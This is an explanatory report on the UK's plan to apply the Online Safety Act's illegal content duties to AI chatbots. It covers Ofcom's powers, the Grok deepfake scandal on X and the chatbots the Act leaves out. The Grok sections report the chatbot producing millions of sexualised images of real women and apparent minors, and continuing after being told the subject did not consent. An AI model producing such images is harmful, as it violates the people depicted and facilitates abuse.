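# The UK's plan to apply the Online Safety Act's illegal content duties to all AI chatbots

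## What the Online Safety Act requires of online services

In February 2026 Keir Starmer's government promised to make every AI chatbot provider comply with the illegal content duties of the Online Safety Act 2023. In April the Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers the power to do this by regulations, but providers have no new duties under it until ministers use that power. No draft regulations seem to have appeared by early December 2026, and ministers must lay either a draft or a progress report before Parliament by the end of that month.

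Parliament wrote the duties with social networks and search engines in mind, and much of the later argument about chatbots is about whether those duties fit other kinds of services.

### The services the Act covers

Ofcom, the communications regulator that enforces the Act, lists three kinds of covered service in *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025): user-to-user services, search services, and services that publish pornography.

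A user-to-user service is one on which a user can come across content that another user has generated, uploaded or shared. Social networks are one example, and the government's explainer *Online Safety Act* (2025) also lists file storage and sharing sites, video-sharing platforms, forums, dating services and instant messaging. Under section 3 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a service qualifies if it has a function that lets users share content with each other, even if nobody has used that function yet, and however small a part of the service the shared content makes up. The duties do not cover emails or ordinary text messages.

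A search service is, or includes, a search engine. Ofcom describes it as a service that lets users search more than one website or database. Many large platforms combine a search engine with user posts. The Act normally treats these platforms as user-to-user services and also applies the search duties to their search engines.

The Act has separate rules for pornography that a provider itself publishes or displays. The provider must use age verification or age estimation that is "highly effective" at telling children from adults, so that children cannot normally encounter the material. Its only other main duties under these rules are to keep a written record of its methods and publish a summary. The illegal content duties do not apply unless the site is also a user-to-user or search service.

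Companies based abroad are not exempt from these duties. The Act covers user-to-user and search services that have a significant number of UK users or treat the UK as a target market. It also covers those that people in the UK can use if there are reasonable grounds to believe that their content poses a material risk of significant harm to people there. The duties apply only to the service's design, operation and use in the UK, so a foreign company does not have to change what it offers elsewhere.

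Apart from pornography publishers, these services all put people in contact with material that came from somebody else, and the Act's definitions reflect this. On a user-to-user service, "illegal content" means only content that a user has generated, uploaded or shared and that another user may encounter there. On a search service, the duties cover what people find in search results or by clicking on them. When a user-to-user provider assesses its risks, it must consider how easily, quickly and widely content can spread.

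Rei-Anderson (2026), a lecturer in law and technology, concludes in *Grokking the Online Safety Act* that the whole law is structured around limiting the spread of bad material. Rei-Anderson notes that the Act passed nearly a year after ChatGPT's release but still mainly reflects earlier concerns. Its definitions support the conclusion that it focuses on spread. Ofcom confirms that the Act treats an AI-made picture posted on a social network exactly as it would a photograph. But when a chatbot makes the same picture for one person who doesn't share it, there may be no second user to encounter it, which is the main reason for the gap that ministers promised to close.

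### The illegal content duties

Content is illegal under the Act if it amounts to a criminal offence. The offence may be using the words or images, possessing or viewing them, or publishing them. The Act divides offences into two groups, and providers have very different obligations for each.

Priority offences are the crimes listed in three schedules to the Act. One schedule covers terrorism, another covers child sexual exploitation and abuse, and the third includes fraud, intimate image abuse, extreme pornography, controlling or coercive behaviour, assisting suicide, people smuggling and the sale of illegal drugs or weapons. Providers must act against content involving these offences before anyone complains about it. The Act covers other offences only if the victim or intended victim is an individual, and a provider's duty to remove content involving them begins when it learns of the content.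 The Act excludes some offences altogether, such as those concerning intellectual property or the safety of goods.

Providers must first carry out a "suitable and sufficient" risk assessment. For a user-to-user service, the provider must consider who its users are and how likely they are to encounter each kind of priority illegal content, assessing each kind separately. It must also assess how likely people are to use the service to commit or facilitate a priority offence, which features raise that risk, and how severe the resulting harm might be. It must take its business model into account as well. The provider must keep a written record of the assessment, keep it up to date, and carry out another before making any significant change to the service. For example, a forum that wants to add private messaging would have to assess how the feature might affect the risk of grooming before switching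 it on, if the change is significant for that forum.

Next come the measures that answer those risks. Section 10 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* requires a user-to-user provider to take proportionate steps in the design or operation of its service towards three ends:

- preventing people from encountering priority illegal content;
- reducing and managing the risk that people use the service to commit or facilitate a priority offence;
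- reducing and managing the risks of harm that the assessment has identified.

The steps can involve almost any part of the business, including algorithms, terms of use, content moderation, staff policies and decisions to block users. Which steps are proportionate depends in particular on the findings of the risk assessment and on the provider's size and capacity. A small hobby forum therefore need not build the same systems as a global platform, but a small service that finds serious risks cannot rely on its size alone to justify doing less.

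The middle item on that list matters more for chatbots than it may seem to, because it covers what people do with a service as well as what they see there. The Act has no equivalent for search services. Their providers must assess and reduce the risk that users encounter illegal content in results, but they do not have to assess whether the search engine is useful to criminals.

A user-to-user provider must run systems designed to minimise how long priority illegal content stays up, which in practice means looking for it. Its systems must also be designed to take down illegal content of any kind swiftly once the provider learns of it. The 2023 text does not define "swiftly" in hours, but in April 2026 Parliament added a 48-hour takedown duty for intimate images shared without consent, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. Search engines do not host the pages they list, so their providers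 must instead minimise the risk that users encounter illegal content in results.

All of these duties concern a provider's systems. Providers must have proportionate processes designed to prevent and remove illegal posts, so a single illegal post on a large network does not prove a breach. This makes the regime workable for services that carry millions of items a day, but it also means that a provider may have broken no duty even when an item on its service harms someone.

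Providers must let users easily report illegal content. Anyone in the UK who is the subject of the content must also be able to report it, as must the parent of a child who uses the service or appears in the content. A woman without an account on a network can therefore report a fake nude of herself there. Providers must also run a complaints procedure that is easy to use, including for children, and that leads to appropriate action. It must be open to people who think the provider is failing in its duties and to users who think it has wrongly removed their posts or banned them.

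When choosing safety measures, a provider must have particular regard to users' privacy and their freedom of expression within the law. Its terms of service must explain how it protects people from illegal content and describe any automated detection it uses to do so, and it must apply those terms consistently. The Act sets no rule for resolving conflicts between thorough detection and private communication, and leaves much of that judgement to providers and Ofcom.

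### Illegal content and content harmful to children

Separate duties protect children from material that is legal for adults to see. They apply to user-to-user and search services that children are likely to use, and they require their own risk assessment.

The Act grades content that is harmful to children by seriousness. "Primary priority content" is pornography and anything that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for suicide, self-injury or eating disorders. User-to-user services must prevent children of any age from encountering it. "Priority content" includes bullying, abuse and incitement to hatred based on characteristics such as race or religion, depictions of serious violence, dangerous stunts, and encouragement to take harmful substances. Protection from priority content can vary with the child's age. A third class covers any other kind of content that presents a material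 risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children in the UK.

A single subject can include both illegal and legal content. Some posts about suicide are criminal under the Suicide Act 1961, and providers must protect everyone from them. Other posts encourage suicide without meeting the test for a crime. Services must keep these from children, but adults may lawfully read them.

The February 2026 promise covered only illegal content. The government's press release, *PM: "No platform gets a free pass"* (2026), committed ministers to making all chatbot providers "abide by illegal content duties", and left possible limits on children's use of chatbots to a separate consultation. So a chatbot that urged a 13-year-old to try a dangerous stunt would not, in most cases, break the promised rules, because the advice would be harmful but probably not a crime. Readers could easily have missed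 this limit, since the government presented the whole package as a way to keep children safe.

### Ofcom's codes

The duties are broad, so a provider would struggle to know what to build from the statute alone. Ofcom's codes of practice recommend specific measures for particular kinds of service.

A provider that takes the relevant measures in a code legally counts as having complied with the duty they relate to. It may choose other measures instead, but must then keep a written record of which recommendations it has not followed, what it does in their place, and how that satisfies the duty. Departing from a code does not by itself make a provider liable to legal proceedings, but courts and Ofcom must take the code into account where it is relevant. Although the codes are formally recommendations, companies have strong reasons to follow them, because doing so gives them certainty and means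 they don't have to justify alternatives.

Ofcom must consult on drafts of its codes, and the finished text goes before Parliament. The latest changes are now at the parliamentary stage. The minister for online safety announced them on 16 November 2026 in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026). They amend four codes and add a new one on proactive technology. They recommend wider use of hash matching, which compares files with a database of known illegal material, to find both child sexual abuse material and terrorist content. A newly made image has no entry in such a database, so Ofcom also recommends that relevant providers use technology to detect previously unidentified abuse images. Unless either House objects within a 40-day period, Ofcom may issue the changes, which take effect 21 days later, so they cannot be in force before 2027.

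### Penalties and dates

Ofcom can fine a provider up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For the largest technology companies, the maximum runs to billions of pounds. Senior managers can also be prosecuted if they fail to ensure that their company answers Ofcom's demands for information. Ofcom has already fined platforms that failed to protect users from illegal content and pornography, according to *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Woodhouse, 2026).

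If a company ignores a fine, Ofcom can ask a court for orders against the businesses that the service depends on. A service restriction order can require payment firms, advertising networks or search engines to stop dealing with the service or promoting it. An access restriction order can require internet providers to block the service in the UK, or app stores to withdraw its app there. Only a court can make either order, and it must be satisfied that the order is appropriate for preventing harm and proportionate to the risk. It can make an access restriction order only if a service restriction order has failed to prevent significant harm, or would be unlikely to prevent it. If a breach is likely and the danger is too serious to wait for proof, the court can make an interim order.

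The Act became law on 26 October 2023, but the illegal content duties took effect almost seventeen months later, mainly because the Act did not allow those safety duties to apply until the first codes about them were in force. Ofcom's illegal content codes went to Parliament in December 2024. Providers had to complete their first risk assessments by 16 March 2025, and the duties have applied since 17 March 2025, according to the government's collection page *Online Safety Act* (2026). The children's duties followed on 25 July 2025. Other parts of the Act have yet to take effect, and Woodhouse gives mid-2027 as the expected date for full implementation.

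## Grok on X and Ofcom's investigation

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, which also owned the social network X in January 2026. People can use Grok through its own app and website, or on X, where its public account replies to users who mention it. Most of the images that caused the scandal came from that account. X's restrictions and Ofcom's investigation have also focused on X, which leaves the app and website as a separate and less settled problem.

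### How the images spread

In August 2025 xAI added a "spicy mode" to Grok's website that could produce nudity and other adult content, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics. Users of X were also asking Grok's account to undress people in photographs, and these requests increased during December. Holyrood, a Scottish politics magazine, dates the launch of the image feature at the centre of the case to 29 December.

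Demand soared on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images posted by Grok's account between that day and 8 January. That was about 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine days.

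Most of these images appeared in replies to other people's posts. For AI Forensics' first report on the episode, *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and in nearly all of those the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. A user could therefore have Grok alter a stranger's photograph, and Grok's account would publish the result beneath her post, where she and anyone else reading it could see it. This took a single step, whereas a user of an ordinary chatbot would have had to save the image and post it somewhere. Fortune (2026) reported that this public visibility made the problem worse.

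Bouchaud also collected 20,000 of the images, requested by some 8,500 users. Around 53% showed people in "minimal attire" such as underwear or bikinis, and 81% of those people were women. Only 6% of the images showed public figures whom the software could recognise, which suggests that most of the people shown were ordinary users or minor influencers. The New York Times reporters also found both well-known actresses and musicians and people with no public profile among the women.

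About 2% of Bouchaud's sample showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. Bouchaud checked these images by hand and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire, mostly bikinis or transparent clothes. Some of the children in the wider group looked younger than five. In many cases a teenager had posted a picture of herself and asked Grok for something innocent, and other users then had Grok sexualise it. The sample also contained Nazi imagery and ISIS propaganda, so Grok's safeguards were weak against more than sexual images.

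### How many images there were

The two main estimates of the total used different methods. Conger and colleagues took their count of posts from Tweet Binder, a company that collects data from X. They ran 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and then checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women. They called this figure conservative, and it excludes images of men and children.

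The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images it believed Grok had made between 29 December and 8 January. An AI tool classed 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised. From that share, the CCDH estimated that Grok had made 3,002,712 sexualised images of adults and children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sample included 101 sexualised images that probably showed children, which scales up to 23,338.

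The second total is much less certain than its five digits suggest. The sample included only 101 cases, so sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, even if the tool had classified every image correctly.

Much of the gap between 1.8 million and three million comes from what each group counted. The CCDH included men and children, and counted images of anyone in swimwear, underwear or similarly revealing clothing as sexualised. It did not look at what users had asked for, so its estimate mixes altered photographs of real people with pictures of people who do not exist, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out. Neither estimate shows how many images were made without consent, how many broke UK law or how many people in the UK saw them.

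Even so, the lower estimate averages more than 8,000 sexualised images of women an hour over nine days. For comparison, Conger and colleagues cite research that found Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Videos and still images are not equivalent, but the difference in scale is very large.

The CCDH also found that 29 of the 101 images of children were still publicly accessible in X posts on 15 January. Even when X had removed a post, the image file could remain online at its own address. These findings are directly relevant to the Act's takedown duties, although the CCDH's figures do not show which images anyone had reported to X.

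### What X changed in January

The earliest apparent admissions came from Grok. On 28 December its account posted an apology for sexualised images of two young girls, and GB News' *Elon Musk's X under fire from Ofcom* quoted the chatbot as saying it had "identified lapses in safeguards". A chatbot can produce an apology whenever a user asks for one, so these posts are poor evidence of what the company knew or was doing. Musk put the responsibility on users in his own statement on 3 January, saying that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it.

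Starmer told the Commons that using Grok to produce such images was "disgusting". Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said on 9 January that Ofcom would have the government's full support if it used its powers to have X blocked in the UK. Only a court could order such a block. In an update on 3 February, Ofcom (2026) said that the law set a high bar for these orders and that it was unlikely to seek them routinely because of their effect on freedom of expression.

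X made its first significant change on 8 or 9 January (accounts differ on the date), when it limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, but subscribers could still generate them. AI Forensics complained that X had made money from the limit instead of removing the capability. In its data, verified users accounted for 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards.

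On 14 January, X announced a second change. It said Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and this time the limit applied to subscribers too. X also said it would block users from generating such images on X in countries where they are illegal. It declared "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity.

The restrictions had a measurable effect on X. AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from around half in late December to less than 10% by 13–14 January. This timing suggests that X tightened its safeguards before or just as it announced the second change. It also suggests that the company could have introduced effective limits from the start, since it needed only about two weeks to do so.

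### What Grok still produced

X's announcement did not cover Grok's separate app and website. In early January, AI Forensics, reporting with the magazine Wired, had found that users of the website could make material far more explicit than what Grok's account posted on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), AI Forensics' summary of its update, reports that on 19 January, five days after X's announcement, the group was still finding sexual images made with xAI's generator that seemed to depict minors. It passed them to French regulators and to a French organisation that handles reports of child abuse material.

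Nine Reuters journalists then tested the chatbot. *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (Reuters, 3 February 2026) reported that Grok still produced such images even when the journalists said the person depicted did not consent. It did so in 45 of 55 attempts in the first round and 29 of 43 in a second, according to *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images* (Particle.news). Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused comparable requests.

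The journalists chose their own requests, so these figures do not show how often Grok produced such images in everyday use. The comparison with rival systems is more informative because it shows that other large companies had managed to block requests that Grok still accepted.

The problem was smaller on X, but X had not solved it. The Reuters report in the Irish Examiner, *Grok still produces sexualized images*, said that Grok's public account was no longer producing "the same flood" of sexualised images. Conger and colleagues had found in January that the account ignored most requests for bikini pictures but still made some similar but milder images. The Indian news site MediaNama found that it still undressed women in photographs for some paying users, with limits that varied between accounts.

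After an NBC report in April, X's safety team said it prohibited users from generating explicit deepfakes without consent. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that journalists had since found such deepfakes still on Grok's website. The two companies did not answer questions about them, but the images and videos soon disappeared.

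### Whether government action removed the function

The press release for Starmer's February announcement, *PM*, said that the government had called out the images and that this "subsequently led to the function being removed". It therefore claimed both that the function had gone and that the British government had caused its removal. Starmer said the action on Grok had sent a clear message to platforms.

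The press release's claim that the function had gone was mostly right about Grok's public account on X but wrong about Grok as a whole. By mid-January, X had removed most of its users' ability to have the public account undress real people in images, though MediaNama's tests suggest not all of it. Grok could still make such images, and Reuters had published evidence of this twelve days before the press release came out.

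The timing gives some support to the claim that pressure led X to act. On 5 January, Ofcom demanded an explanation from X by 9 January, and X limited the feature to subscribers around the deadline. Ofcom opened its formal investigation on 12 January, and X announced the broader restriction two days later. But Ofcom is independent of ministers, so its pressure on X was not simply government pressure.

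Other governments were also putting pressure on X. French authorities had opened an investigation on 2 January. India's technology ministry demanded that X remove unlawful content and ordered a review of Grok, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok. Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked the chatbot by 12 January, a much more drastic step than any Britain had taken. California's attorney general opened an investigation on the day X announced its second change. British pressure probably contributed, but its effect can't be separated from that of the other governments using these dates.

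The press release also weakened its own case for a new law, because ministers would have had less need for one if government pressure had really removed the function. The stronger argument was that the images had become much rarer on X, where the Act applied, while Grok's app and website could still produce them.

### Ofcom's investigation of X

X is a user-to-user service, so the illegal content duties already applied to the images that Grok's account posted there. Ofcom (2026) announced its investigation on 12 January, a week after first contacting the company. X had replied by Ofcom's deadline, and Ofcom had rapidly assessed the evidence. The investigation is formally into X Internet Unlimited Company, which provides X.

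Ofcom initially investigated whether X had met its duties to assess the risk of illegal content, including intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material (CSAM), to prevent such content and to remove it swiftly. It also examined X's regard for users' privacy and its duties to assess the risks to children and keep them away from pornography.

The risk assessment could prove especially important. If the image feature counted as a significant change, X needed a written assessment before launch, and Ofcom can check whether one exists. It is harder to judge whether X did enough to prevent misuse, because it only had to take proportionate steps. The outside estimates suggest a failure that would be hard to explain as a few missed posts. AI Forensics adds that users did not have to get round any safeguards, so X could hardly argue that it had not foreseen the misuse. X could point to the restrictions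 it introduced within about two weeks. Ofcom has not yet said which argument it finds more persuasive.

When X announced its second change, Ofcom called it "a welcome development" but continued its investigation. It sent X legally binding demands for information the following week, and more later. A company that does not answer such demands fully and accurately can expect a fine. Ofcom's own researchers also went onto X in February and March to record how the site and Grok's account worked, according to its *Transparency notice* (2023), a page it updates as new research begins.

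Ofcom did not open an equivalent investigation into xAI because it concluded that the Act did not let it investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service in this case. It did consider the narrower question of whether xAI had broken the rule that publishers of pornography must check users' ages. Ofcom had already fined an AI "nudification" site for lacking such checks. An age-check case would address children's access to the material but would not help an adult whose photograph someone had altered.

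In May, X made public commitments to Ofcom about illegal hate and terrorist content, including a promise to review users' reports of it more quickly. These commitments are separate from the Grok case, although news reports have often covered the two together. Ofcom (2026) published an update on 14 October after receiving X's first quarterly report. X had met the agreed targets for speed, but Ofcom remained concerned about how it handled the content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). That article also repeats a finding by Reuters, not Ofcom, that Grok would still sexualise people who had not consented. The finding seems to be the one from February.

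On the same day, Ofcom narrowed the Grok investigation. Ofcom's case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), reports that the evidence so far had revealed a fault in X's age checks. In certain circumstances, users who had not proved they were adults could still open pornographic posts. X fixed the fault when Ofcom raised it. The fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had prompted the investigation.

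Ofcom then stopped investigating X's compliance with the duties on children's risk assessments, children's safety and complaints about content harmful to children. It made no findings on whether X had broken these duties and may return to them if new information appears. The investigation now concentrates on illegal content, including X's risk assessment and its systems for reports and complaints. It still covers sexualised images of children, because child sexual abuse material is illegal content whoever sees it.

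Six days later Ofcom's new chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, gave evidence to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2026) and defended the regulator against complaints that it was slow and legalistic. He told MPs that Ofcom had not known what Grok had done until it got into the investigation. He also named X as a company that "has changed", but did not say whether he meant its handling of Grok or its promises on hate and terrorism.

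Ofcom has not yet decided whether it has reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law. If it decides that it does, it must issue a provisional notice of contravention with its evidence, and X can respond in full before a final decision. Ofcom does not seem to have issued such a notice by early December 2026, almost eleven months after it opened the investigation. It said in October that it aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

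If Ofcom finds against X, it could fine X and order it to take specific steps to comply or to remedy the harm. But the finding would rest on X's duties as a social network, and would not by itself extend those duties to images that people make privately in Grok's app.

### The data protection and European inquiries

The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, opened its own investigation on 3 February into how X and xAI developed and deployed Grok. The regulator is asking whether they used people's personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they built in enough safeguards against harmful altered images. Data protection law can apply to xAI because a photograph of an identifiable woman is her personal data, even if no one else sees the altered version.

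The European Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It is examining how X handled the risks from the images. It is also examining X's use of Grok to power the systems that recommend posts, according to *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* (2026), a comparison of the cases by the law firm RPC. Neither the Commission nor the Information Commissioner's Office seems to have announced an outcome by early December. The EU law has much the same gap as the British one. AI Forensics noted in January that the Act covered X but not Grok's own website and apps.

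## Which AI chatbots the Act left out

Ofcom could investigate the images on X but not the making of similar images in Grok's own app, because the Act covers only some chatbots. Ofcom had explained the limits on 18 December 2025, less than two weeks before the Grok images spread. A chatbot is outside the Act if:

- people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users;
- it does not search more than one website or database when it answers;
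- it cannot generate pornographic content.

The Act leaves out a chatbot only if it meets all three conditions. If it fails any of them, the Act applies, and the provider's duties depend on which one it fails. The provider has the user-to-user duties if the chatbot lets users share content, and the search duties if it searches the web. If the Act applies only because of pornography, the provider mainly has to check users' ages.

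Even when the Act covers a service, it may not cover everything the chatbot produces. In a note to its statement of 3 February 2026, Ofcom said that the illegal content and children's safety duties apply to AI-generated content only if users share it with each other or come across it in or through search results. A private exchange that involves neither sharing nor searching is outside those duties.

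The gap affects companies' duties but does not make users' conduct lawful. Possessing sexual images of children, real or artificial, was already a crime, and on 6 February it also became a crime to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one. Someone who used a chatbot outside the Act to make such an image could be prosecuted, but the company running the chatbot had no duty under the Act to make creating it harder.

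### Grok's replies on X

When Grok's account posts an altered photograph on X, other users can see it, so the first condition is not met and X has the full set of illegal content duties. Ofcom has based its investigation on those duties. They cover only user-generated content, however, and a court might still have to decide whether Grok's posts count, because its account belongs to the group of companies that runs X.

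Under section 55 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, content made with an automated tool still counts as a user's if the user "applied" the tool. Someone who tags Grok and tells it to undress a woman seems to be doing that. *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026), by the law firm Winston Taylor, argues that for chatbots used this way, the test is who applied the tool, not who controls it. But it also argues that the output of an account controlled by the provider is not user-generated, whether a person or a chatbot runs the account. Both arguments cover Grok's account on X, because users apply it as a tool and the provider controls it.

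Another part of section 55 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* gives some support to Ofcom's approach. It defines "provider content" for an exemption covering comments and reviews. The definition includes material that a provider publishes through an automated tool on its service, but excludes anything already user-generated. This suggests that a user's part in making an image takes priority over the company's, although the rule was written for a different purpose. The question no longer arises once another user reposts the image, because that user has then shared it.

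### The standalone Grok app

In its February statement, Ofcom said it could not pursue xAI over illegal images that people made in Grok's own app, because the Act does not generally cover images and videos that a chatbot creates without searching the internet. It does cover pornographic images, which require age checks, and images that people can share with other users of the chatbot.

On this reasoning, it would make little difference if Grok could also search the web. A picture Grok makes by altering a photograph is not a search result, even if the same app gives search results for other questions.

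Ofcom ruled out a case about creating illegal images, but made no general finding about the other functions of xAI's version of Grok. The law firm CMS read the decision more broadly in *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, taking it to mean that this version has no user-to-user or search element and so falls outside the Act altogether. The difference could matter if a later complaint concerned illegal material that Grok had found online, or images that its users could share with each other.

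Ofcom did not rule out a case over xAI's age checks, and it continued to demand answers from the company about Grok's risks. Rei-Anderson is certain that the pornography rules apply to Grok, because its terms of service explicitly allow users to generate pornography. But those rules would not require xAI to assess or reduce the risk that adults would use Grok to make illegal images.

### Assistants that search the web

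ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are general assistants that can answer from their underlying models or look things up online. Under Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024), a standalone tool of this kind is a search service if, for example, it answers a health question with live results from health websites and patient forums.

Ofcom was more cautious about particular products. In *The Era of Answer Engines*, a discussion paper on AI search, it declined to say whether any specific provider was running a regulated search service. Figueiredo (2025), in *AI chatbots tackled 'case by case' under UK online safety law*, reported that the regulator had admitted ChatGPT was in a grey area. Mark Bunting, a senior Ofcom official, said Ofcom was dealing with chatbots case by case.

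Ofcom settled part of the question on 10 July 2026, when it published its *Register of categorised services*, a list of large services with additional duties. The register lists ChatGPT as a regulated search service because it includes ChatGPT Search, which has more than seven million UK users in an average month. OpenAI therefore has the search duties described earlier, as well as some extra ones for large services. But according to a footnote, Ofcom made no finding that the extra duties apply to the chatbot when its output is not search content. *OSA categorisation*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, also interprets the entry as covering the search function and not the underlying ChatGPT service.

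Suppose someone asks ChatGPT where to buy an illegal drug. If it searches the web and links to a dealer's site, that link is search content and OpenAI's duties apply to it. If the model gives the dealer's address from memory, the duties don't seem to apply, even though the user asked the same question in the same app and got the same information.

Google Search is on the register, but Gemini and Grok are not. The Act may still apply to them. Ofcom's *FAQs* (2026) explain that the regulator had not finished assessing some services, and that every service within the Act's scope must act on illegal content whether or not it is on the register. By the reasoning in the 2024 letter, Gemini is a search service if it supplies live results from several websites, and the duties would cover those results.

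Lawyers disagree about how much of a searching chatbot's answer counts as search content. The Act defines search results as content presented in response to "a search request made by the user". Rei-Anderson doubts that this covers a search the chatbot decides to make on the user's behalf. Winston Taylor notes that the definition is not limited to copies of other people's material, so it could cover a summary the chatbot writes from what it finds. Winston Taylor's reading seems more practical, because otherwise a company could avoid much of its responsibility for search results by having a chatbot paraphrase them.

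It is also unclear whether a chatbot that uses another company's search engine counts as a search service. Under Part 12 of the Act, *Interpretation and final provisions* (2024), a service does not "include" a search engine if whoever controls the engine controls no other part of the service. A start-up that buys its search results from a larger firm might therefore argue that it does not run a search service. Winston Taylor considers this issue crucial and unresolved. It is less of a problem for ChatGPT, which Ofcom has already classified. The European Commission has also designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under EU law, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*, but this does not affect its status in Britain.

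### Companion bots

A companion bot plays the part of a friend or partner. If it answers only in text from its own model, and its users cannot share anything with each other, it meets all three conditions, so its provider has no duties under the Act, either to tackle illegal content or to protect children. If the bot encouraged a teenager to kill himself, Ofcom could not use the Act to ask whether the company had assessed that risk.

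Winston Taylor counts Replika, an app that offers AI companions, among the chatbots the Act left out, and compares it to a game in which players never meet. It distinguishes Replika from services such as Girlfriend GPT, where users can share the characters they create.

Sharing characters can bring a service within the Act even if every conversation is private. Ofcom wrote its 2024 letter after learning that users of one platform had created "virtual clones" of real people, including Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, two British girls who had died. In the letter, Ofcom treats a platform as a user-to-user service if it lets people create such bots and make them available to others. Ofcom also counts any text, images or videos that the bots produce as user-generated content, so the platform must deal with them if they are illegal.

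Rei-Anderson questions that last step. User-generated content has to be something another user may encounter through the service, and a conversation between one person and a bot probably is not. Ofcom's February 2026 note seems to support this objection, since it excludes one-to-one exchanges that involve no searching or sharing.

There is a reasonable case for the 2024 view, however. If the person who built the clone counts as generating its replies with an automated tool, the stranger talking to it is another user who encounters them. The duties would then cover the clone's replies to the stranger but not the creator's own conversations with it, so the same words could be regulated for one person and not the other.

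### Image generators and pornography

An image generator with no search or sharing features is outside the Act if it cannot produce pornography. For example, its provider does not have to assess whether criminals might use it to fake documents for fraud. If someone posts one of its pictures on a social network, the network has duties concerning that picture, but the generator's provider still has none.

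The pornography condition depends on what the generator can do, so a provider that bans explicit pictures in its terms of use may still fall under the Act. If the generator's filters are too weak to stop users producing pornography, the provider must check users' ages but still has no illegal content duties. It could therefore comply with this part of the Act while adults used its generator to make child sexual abuse material.

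The same age-check duty applies to a chatbot that produces pornography, but it covers only images, video and audio, as Ofcom explained in its 2024 letter. A chatbot that describes sex or plays out sexual scenes only in writing therefore meets the third condition. Baroness Owen of Alderley Edge, a Conservative peer, told the House of Lords in late 2025 about companion bots that had sexual chats with users who said they were under age. A private, text-only bot of this kind could be completely outside the Act.

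A pornographic chatbot can have wider duties if it also lets users share content. On 15 January 2026 Ofcom began investigating Novi, the company behind the AI service Joi.com. *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*, by the law firm Katten, reports that the case concerns section 12 of the Act, on protecting children, and section 36, on assessing whether children are likely to use a service. Section 12 applies to user-to-user services, so Ofcom seems to think Joi.com does more than publish its own pornography. If that is right, the illegal content duties also apply to what its users share.

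### The dispute over the word "loophole"

Ministers were already looking at these limits before the Grok scandal. The technology secretary told Parliament on 3 December 2025 that the government was exploring how chatbots interacted with the Act, according to a written answer from Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister. The website Parallel Parliament republished the answer in *Internet* (2026).

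Peers had also been pressing for clarity. Baroness Boycott, supporting an amendment by her fellow crossbench peer Baroness Kidron, complained that some companies thought generative AI was a search service and so completely within the Act, while others argued the opposite. In the same debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, Baroness Owen asked how the law could have remained in "a state of ambiguity for so long".

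Boycott was right that the uncertainty mattered. A company that believes it is outside the Act has little reason to carry out a risk assessment, and Ofcom then has to challenge it before the duties have any effect. But she overstated the effect of classifying a chatbot as a search service. The later decision on ChatGPT showed that this does not bring everything the chatbot writes within the Act.

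The UK government has described the problem as a fairly small defect. Its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), which explained to Parliament in March why ministers wanted a power to amend the Act, attributed the exclusion of some chatbots to "certain technicalities" in how they operate. In July, *Growing up in the online world* (2026), by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), called the exclusion a "loophole" and said the Act already covered the majority of the chatbots children use most.

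Rei-Anderson thinks the word "loophole" understates the problem. In a guest post for the blog of CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, the lecturer argues that a law focused on the spread of material may do little about a chatbot that generates material for the person who asked for it. The conversation itself harms some users, even if no single message is illegal or clearly harmful.

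The argument also draws on the wording of the duties. Providers must assess how widely content may spread, which makes little sense for a chatbot's private answer. They must also consider the risks from their "algorithms", a word the Act uses 22 times without defining. Rei-Anderson suspects it refers to the systems that choose what people see on social media, not the models that write a chatbot's replies. Simply adding chatbots to the list of regulated services might therefore achieve little.

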